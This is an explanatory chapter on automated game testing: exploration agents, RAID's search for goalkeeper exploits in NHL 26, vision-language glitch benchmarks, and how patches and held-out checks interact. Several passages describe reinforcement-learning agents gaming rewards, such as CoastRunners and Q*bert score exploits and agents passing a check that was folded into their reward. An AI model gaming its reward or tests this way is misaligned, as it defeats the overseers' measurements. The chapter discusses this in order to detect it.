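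## Finding, fixing and keeping exploits

A game tester has to get the game into a faulty state, notice that something is wrong, and reproduce the fault so that a programmer can find the cause. Different people may do different steps. With the crash that led to arbitrary code execution in the Mario games, a casual player reached the faulty state and speedrunners did the rest.

Automated methods usually help with one or two of these steps and leave the rest to people.

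| Step | Example: a wall with no collider | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the state | Walk into the right part of the wall | Agents that explore or play well |
| Notice the fault | Realise that the wall should have stopped the character | Crash logs, measurements, models that examine images |
| Reproduce it | Walk through the wall again and record how | Saved inputs and save states |

### Agents that explore

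An agent that presses buttons at random usually dies or gets stuck early. An agent trained to win gets further, but it keeps to a good route and ignores the rest of the level. For example, the agents that Bergdahl and colleagues trained at Electronic Arts had no reason to try a gap in a wall unless it led towards a goal.

In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues instead rewarded agents for going to parts of a map they had seldom visited. In a common version of this method, the nth visit to a place earns 1/√n points, so the first visit earns 1 point and the hundredth earns 0.1. This rewards the agent for going through any gap that leads to unfamiliar ground. But someone still has to check the map of its visits for places it shouldn't have gone.

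Finding bugs that appear only after a difficult fight takes skilled play as well as exploration. Wuji, a testing system that Yan Zheng and colleagues presented in 2019, evolves a group of policies and judges each one by how well it plays and how much of the game it visits. For example, a policy that wins 60 per cent of its fights and visits 200 places is worth keeping, and so is one that wins 10 per cent and visits 900. But a policy that wins 50 per cent and visits 150 is worse than the first in both respects. Wuji found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games, which the developers confirmed. One of the games in the study had 30 human testers, according to *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues, 2022).

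### An agent that looks for slow frames

Tufano and colleagues built RELINE, a system that looks for places where a game slows down. A program can detect slowdowns without human judgement by timing how long each frame takes to draw. RELINE adds together two rewards for its agent, one for playing well and one for finding slow frames.

The researchers first tried it with planted bugs in two simple games. In CartPole, the player balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze. Each bug was just a marked area, and the agent earned 50 points the first time it entered the area in each game. The table gives the average number of games, out of 1,000, in which an agent found every bug.

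| Game | RELINE | Agent trained only to play | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, two bugs | 102 | 5 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, four bugs | 879 | 25 | 1 |

These results mainly confirm that an agent goes where it is rewarded for going, since the researchers had rewarded it for entering the marked areas. A test on SuperTuxKart, an open-source racing game, is more informative because the researchers hadn't planted anything for the agent to find. They timed an ordinary trained driver and set a limit of 18.36 milliseconds for four frames, which was five standard deviations above the driver's average, with an allowance for the extra load during training. RELINE found 173 points on the track that exceeded the limit in more than half of its visits, compared with 33 for the agent trained only to drive and 90 for random play. All the random player's points were near the starting line because it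 never got any further.

Four frames in 18.36 milliseconds is about 218 frames a second, so no player would notice the slowdown. The researchers used a powerful server and the lowest graphics settings, and these points are slow only compared with the rest of the track. Neighbouring points may have the same cause, so the 173 slow points could come from far fewer faults. Training took about 30 hours, compared with three for the ordinary driver.

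The reward could itself have led to reward hacking, because a kart parked on a slow point could earn 10 points a step, as much as the fastest driving. The trained agent visited each slow point an average of 89 times in 1,000 races, which gives no sign that it parked there.

### RAID and the hockey goalkeeper

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one good solution, which is a drawback for testers who want a list of weaknesses. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) at Electronic Arts addressed this with *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (RAID), which they used to test the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26.

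The agent controls one attacker, and the only other player is the goalkeeper. It uses two sticks and five buttons, as a person would, and acts only once every five frames. Software smooths its stick movements so that human players should be able to copy what it learns. The agent receives the positions, speeds and directions of the puck, net and goalkeeper, along with its last eight actions. It earns rewards for goals, for getting the puck closer to the net and for taking shots the game rates as good chances.

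For comparison, the team trained 20 agents separately with this reward, which took between 16 and 152 minutes per agent. Nine ended up taking a snapshot, a quick forehand shot, from the left of the goal, and the other eleven took a backhand shot from the right. The developers would probably have had to fix these two weaknesses before they could find a third this way.

RAID gets round this by changing the reward after each agent:

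1. Train an agent until it scores in 90 per cent of attempts or goes 50,000 training steps without improving.
2. Let it score 100 goals, then record its average shooting position and its most common type of shot.
3. Stop rewarding that type of shot within 2 metres of that position.
4. Train a new agent with the changed reward, and repeat.

If p is the position of a shot and k is its type, a new agent earns the normal reward only if, for every recorded strategy with position p′ and type k′,

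k ≠ k′ or |p − p′| > 2 metres.

A backhand and a snap shot from the same spot count as different strategies. If an agent scores in less than 10 per cent of attempts, RAID doesn't record its strategy, because a later agent might do better with the same shot.

The team ran RAID twice on a single PC, once for ten rounds, which took 14 hours, and once for 30 rounds, which took 48 hours. Each run found both moves from the comparison and eight others within ten rounds. In the longer run, 19 of the 30 agents passed the 10 per cent mark, but only three of the last 11 did, so the team stopped there.

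When the team showed its first results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. RAID could still find them because it was running on an outdated build that still contained them. The match is good evidence that RAID finds the kind of weakness testers care about, but not that it finds any they would miss. Fuchs and colleagues don't say how many exploits the testers knew about, so the share that RAID found is unclear. They also don't say which six matched, to avoid helping players exploit the game, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

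RAID can't distinguish an exploit from good hockey, because both produce goals, so game experts had to watch the strategies and judge them. But testers can put acceptable moves on the list before the first round so that no agent earns a reward for them.

The agents also surprised the team by scoring without taking a shot. RAID recorded a strategy only when the agent shot the puck, so it missed these goals until the team corrected it.

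The 2-metre rule can also fail when an agent shoots from more than one area. One agent shot from either of two areas, depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots were more than 2 metres from its average position. In an extreme case, an agent might shoot equally often from two spots 6 metres apart. Its average position would be 3 metres from each, so the rule would exclude neither. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters before recording them. However, a tester with no knowledge of reinforcement learning can understand the simple rule and change the distance.

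### Reading the code instead of playing

A language model can also look for faults in a game's source code without reaching the faulty state. Takahashi (2026) describes one case in *Network expert Glenn Fiedler warns game programmers to fix game code vulnerabilities*. Fiedler, who had been sceptical of AI, used Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5 model to review networking software he had written, which many games use. He says it found security flaws in ten-year-old code that he had thought completely secure.

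This is one developer's account, and security flaws in networking code are a different kind of fault from a weak goalkeeper. Code review is also a poor way to find exploits that arise when many correct rules interact. The goalkeeper's code, for example, may look correct until someone skates at the goalkeeper from an odd angle.

### Can a model see that something is wrong?

Studios record far more automated play than anyone has time to watch, so researchers have tested whether vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can spot glitches in the recordings.

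For *GlitchBench*, Taesiri, Feng and colleagues (2023) collected 593 images of glitches from 205 games, mostly from clips players had posted on Reddit. They showed each image to a model and asked, in separate questions, what was unusual about it and what was wrong with it. They avoided the word "glitch" and offered no list of answers, because a list would have given the model a hint. Another language model then compared each reply with a short description of the glitch.

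The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, averaged 43.4 per cent. It scored 57.2 per cent when the researchers asked what was unusual and 29.5 per cent when they asked what was wrong. In one image from a Batman game, it was raining indoors, but GPT-4V commented on the red colour of Batman's suit. When the researchers asked for a detailed description of each image instead, GPT-4V mentioned the glitch 64.9 per cent of the time, so it could often describe the odd detail without identifying it as the problem.

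Two of the same researchers later worked on a broader test. Taesiri, Ghildyal and colleagues (2025), in *VideoGameQA-Bench*, set 16 models nine tasks based on the work of game testers. These were some of the best scores at launch:

| Task | Best model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an image contains a glitch | GPT-4o | 82.8% |
| Say whether a video contains a glitch | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% |
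| Write an accurate bug report from an image | GPT-4o | 54.0% |
| Compare two images and spot unacceptable changes | o4-mini | 45.2% |
| Find when a glitch starts in a 50-second video | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0% |

The 82.8 per cent, which the researchers present as a step forward from GPT-4V's 57.2 per cent in the earlier test, is a smaller improvement than it looks. The earlier test required a model to describe the glitch, while the new one required only a yes or no. One weak model called nearly every image a glitch and scored 46.7 per cent, which suggests that always answering "no glitch" would have scored about 54 per cent. The 36 per cent for finding the start of a glitch is also less impressive than it sounds, because an answer within five seconds counted as correct and a random guess would be that close about a fifth of the time.

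### Newer tests and false alarms

Many glitches are hard to recognise without knowing how the scene should look. In *RefGlitch-Bench*, Yu, Wiens and colleagues (2026) tested whether a normal image from the same video would help. They planted five types of glitch, such as a robot with a missing arm, in an open-source shooting game and made 1,000 pairs of images, half of which contained a glitch.

| Model | Images shown | Glitches found | Alarms that were correct | Accuracy |
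|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Test image only | 34% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | With a normal image | 64% | 87% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Test image only | 61% | 70% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | With a normal image | 98% | 58% | 63% |

The normal image helped GPT-5 a great deal. With it, Gemini found nearly every glitch but raised so many false alarms that its accuracy fell. Yu and colleagues think Gemini may have mistaken harmless differences, such as a small change of viewpoint, for glitches.

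In real use, nobody has picked out a normal image in advance, so the researchers tried comparing each frame with the most recent one the model had judged normal. On 1,000 frames from real games, this method found 91 per cent of the glitches but also flagged 71 per cent of normal frames. About a third of the frames it chose for comparison contained a glitch.

False alarms matter more outside a benchmark, because most frames of real play are normal. Suppose 1 frame in 100 contains a glitch. In 10,000 frames, a model with these error rates would find 91 of the 100 glitches and raise about 7,000 false alarms. A tester would have to check around 78 alarms for each real glitch found.

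Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026) report better results from a working studio in *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* They took 41 hours of automated test recordings of a first-person shooter from Electronic Arts and reduced 4.3 million frames to 19,738 that captured the main visual changes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini flagged 2,002 of these as containing a bug, and about half the flags were correct. The flagged images are few enough for people to check, and nobody would otherwise have watched the recordings.

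However, the model probably missed many frames that showed bugs. Lu and colleagues give its accuracy as 72 per cent, averaged over videos. If that held across all frames, the model would have been wrong about roughly 5,500 of them. Only about 1,000 of those errors would be false alarms, so the other 4,500 or so would be frames with bugs that it failed to flag. Many of these may show the same bug as a frame it did flag.

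In a sample of 1,000 flagged frames, nearly half showed error messages, which ordinary text-recognition software could have found. Only 3.1 per cent involved physics or collisions, the source of many of the exploits players use. A second model, given old bug reports to help it check the results, raised the share of correct flags to 57 per cent at best and doubled the cost.

The newest models in these studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, both date from 2025, so current models may do better.

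### Which glitches models miss

The models in *VideoGameQA-Bench* had trouble with twisted body positions, slight clipping (where objects overlap), and scenes that made no sense, such as a character holding out both hands as if aiming a gun that wasn't there. They missed real cases of slight clipping and also reported clipping where there was none, which was their most common type of false alarm.

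Some glitches also can't be seen in a single image. *TempGlitch* (Yu, Wiens and colleagues, 2026) separates glitches visible in one frame from those that appear only as a change between frames, such as an object shaking.

Glitches are harder to identify when strange events can be part of the game. In *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a flying boat, which would be a physics failure in one game and normal in another. They asked models to watch 5,238 short videos from 120 games, describe any glitches and say when they happened. The best unaided model scored 26 per cent on a measure that falls when a model misses glitches or reports false ones. The researchers then built a system that collects information about the game and has the model argue for and against each suspected glitch. This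 raised the average score of six open models from 14 to 36 per cent.

Even a perfect glitch detector would miss many exploits, because they look like normal play. When the StarCraft agents let an enemy's shield recover so that they could shoot it down again, every frame looked like ordinary fighting, and the goals in NHL 26 looked like ordinary goals. To recognise these exploits, a reviewer has to know how the player is meant to win and notice that one odd method works far too often.

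### Making it happen again

In a deterministic game, a tester can reproduce a fault by replaying the recorded inputs from the same starting state. Online play, varying frame rates and deliberate randomness make modern games less predictable, so testers may need many attempts. To check RELINE's timings, Tufano and colleagues replayed one lap of SuperTuxKart 300 times. The same parts of the track were slow each time, and the median correlation between two laps' timings was 0.91.

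Testers also need to check whether a fault can still be reproduced after a programmer has tried to fix it. Fuchs and colleagues warn that if RAID finds an exploit before a fix but not afterwards, this doesn't prove that the fix worked. Their two runs with different random starts found mostly the same strategies, but each also found some that the other missed. Suppose a ten-round run, which takes 14 hours of training, has an 80 per cent chance of finding a certain exploit. Even if the fix fails completely, there is a 20 per cent chance that the next run will miss the exploit.

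Running the old agent again doesn't show whether the exploit is fixed either. Its policy depends so closely on how the goalkeeper used to behave that any small change may make it fail, even if a person could still score in the same way. Fuchs and colleagues therefore leave this check to testers, who try to copy the original move by hand.

### Why a patch may only lead to the next exploit

Imagine a grid with three gaps in its walls, where the reward is 1 at the goal and the discount factor is 0.99.

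| Route | Steps | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Gap A | 4 | 0.96 |
| Gap B | 6 | 0.94 |
| Gap C | 9 | 0.91 |
| Intended route | 12 | 0.89 |

Suppose a game has three gaps that an agent can exploit, and the trained agent uses gap A. If the designer fills it and retrains the agent, the agent moves to gap B, and after another fix, to gap C. It takes the intended route only after the designer has filled all three. Gaps B and C may not show up in the first round of training, because the agent gains nothing by using them once it has found the best one.

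RAID uses this cycle to search for new strategies. When it stops rewarding one strategy, the next agent has to find another, much as it would if a patch had completely removed the first. In the 30-round run, ten agents in a row found strategies that passed the 10 per cent mark before one failed to. Some of these strategies may have been legitimate hockey, so they can't be counted as ten exploits, but they show how many alternatives an agent can have.

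Real patches can also create new weaknesses. If a programmer moves the goalkeeper left to stop one shot, the right side of the goal may become easier to hit. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek world, the developers added outer walls to stop agents from running away, and the hiders then pushed ramps through those walls.

After a patch, developers need to run a new round of training as well as check whether the old exploit still works. They can't be certain when to stop. RAID found fewer strategies as it went on, which suggests that it had found most of those its search could reach, but a person or a different algorithm might still find others.

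### Checks that the agent isn't trained on

Researchers who judge an agent only by its reward can't see when the reward is wrong. They need a held-out check, a measure that plays no part in training. In CoastRunners, OpenAI could have counted finished races alongside the score. A rising score with no finished races would have been an obvious warning.

A held-out check is useful only while it stays separate from training. If researchers add it to the reward, the agent may learn to pass the check without doing the task. The same can happen more slowly if they train many agents and always keep the one that does best on the check. They then need a different measure for the final test.

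Researchers can also hold back a version of the world in which a suspicious gap in a wall has been filled. If an agent does well with the gap open and badly with it filled, it was relying on the gap. Without this comparison, two agents with the same score may look equally skilled even though only one can find its way around the wall.

Watching recorded games is the simplest way to catch flaws that nobody has thought to measure. The Q\*bert agent that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained seems to have triggered the score bug in about eight of its 30 test games. At that rate, someone who watched ten random games would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the bug. Watching only the highest-scoring game would also have revealed it. Reviewers should watch the highest-scoring games first and then a random sample, since an exploit may also appear in games with ordinary scores.

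In a large project, people can watch only a small part of the play. A model can choose which recordings they watch, but because of the errors described above, it would be risky to assume the recordings it leaves out contain no exploits.

### Exploits that designers kept

Testing can show that a trick works, but someone still has to decide whether it belongs in the game. Asking the original designers may not settle the question, because they may never have thought about it, and they sometimes change their minds when they see what players do.

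In Quake, a 1996 shooting game, an explosion pushes the player as well as hurting anyone nearby. Players learned to jump and fire a rocket at their own feet, which hurt them but carried them to places they couldn't otherwise reach. Developers of later games treated rocket jumping as a normal skill. In Team Fortress 2, Valve added a rocket launcher that does no damage so that players could practise.

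Combos in fighting games have a similar history. Noritaka Funamizu, a producer of Street Fighter II (1991), said he noticed during testing that a player could land extra hits before the opponent recovered. He thought the timing was too difficult for the trick to be useful and left it in. Players mastered it, and a later version of the game counted the hits on the screen. Fighting game designers now plan combos from the start.

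An exploit can stop being one without anyone fixing it, if the designers add it to T\*, the intended rules. They did so in both cases, and hardly had to change the code because it already allowed the trick.

These tricks were also fairly easy to keep. A rocket jump reduces the player's health, a combo takes practice, and opponents can use the same moves. A trick that wins every time with no risk would have been much harder to accept.

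### Rules that players write

Speedrunners decide for themselves which glitches to allow, by dividing runs into categories. The moderators of a game's leaderboard usually set the rules for each category after discussion with players. In an "any%" run, the player only has to reach the ending, often by any method the game allows. A "100%" run also requires the player to complete a list of tasks, and a "glitchless" run bans glitches.

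"Glitchless" needs a definition for each game. In Minecraft's glitchless category, players may not duplicate items, because doing so relies on a bug, but they may kill the final dragon with exploding beds. The community allows the beds because the developers made them explode in the dragon's world on purpose, although the developers probably didn't plan them as the standard weapon.

Portal's players divide runs more finely, with separate categories for glitchless runs, runs that may use glitches but must stay inside the level, and runs that may leave it, so a player who enjoys precise jumps doesn't have to compete with one who has found a way through the wall.

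These rules are the closest thing most games have to a written T\*. But they cover only tricks that someone has already found, so moderators have to decide where each new one belongs. Two communities could reasonably decide differently about the same kind of trick.

Researchers testing agents could report runs with and without glitches separately, as speedrunners do. If SpeedrunBench did this, for example, readers could tell whether a model had played better or found a shortcut. Someone would have to classify the runs, but speedrunning moderators already do similar work using videos and recorded inputs.

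### When to remove an exploit

The best argument for keeping exploits is that finding and using them can be a skilled and creative way to play. The people who worked out how to run their own code in Super Mario Bros. had to understand the game better than most professional programmers would ever need to. Many old games still have active communities largely because players keep finding new tricks in them. Removing every glitch from Nintendo's old cartridges would take away much of what speedrunners enjoy and protect almost nobody, since the tricks affect only the people who choose to use them.

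An exploit in a competitive game harms other players. If one shot in a hockey game beats the goalkeeper nine times out of ten, everyone who wants to win has to use it, even players who dislike it, and the game's other moves stop mattering. The case for removing an exploit is even stronger if it lets one player run code on another player's computer, because it is then a security hole, not just a clever trick as it was on a Famicom. Giving it a separate leaderboard category doesn't make it acceptable.

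Separate categories work when players can choose which rules to follow. Strangers in an online match can't choose, so the developer has to decide for them. For a research environment, the decision depends on what the researchers want to measure, and they should report any loophole they leave in place.
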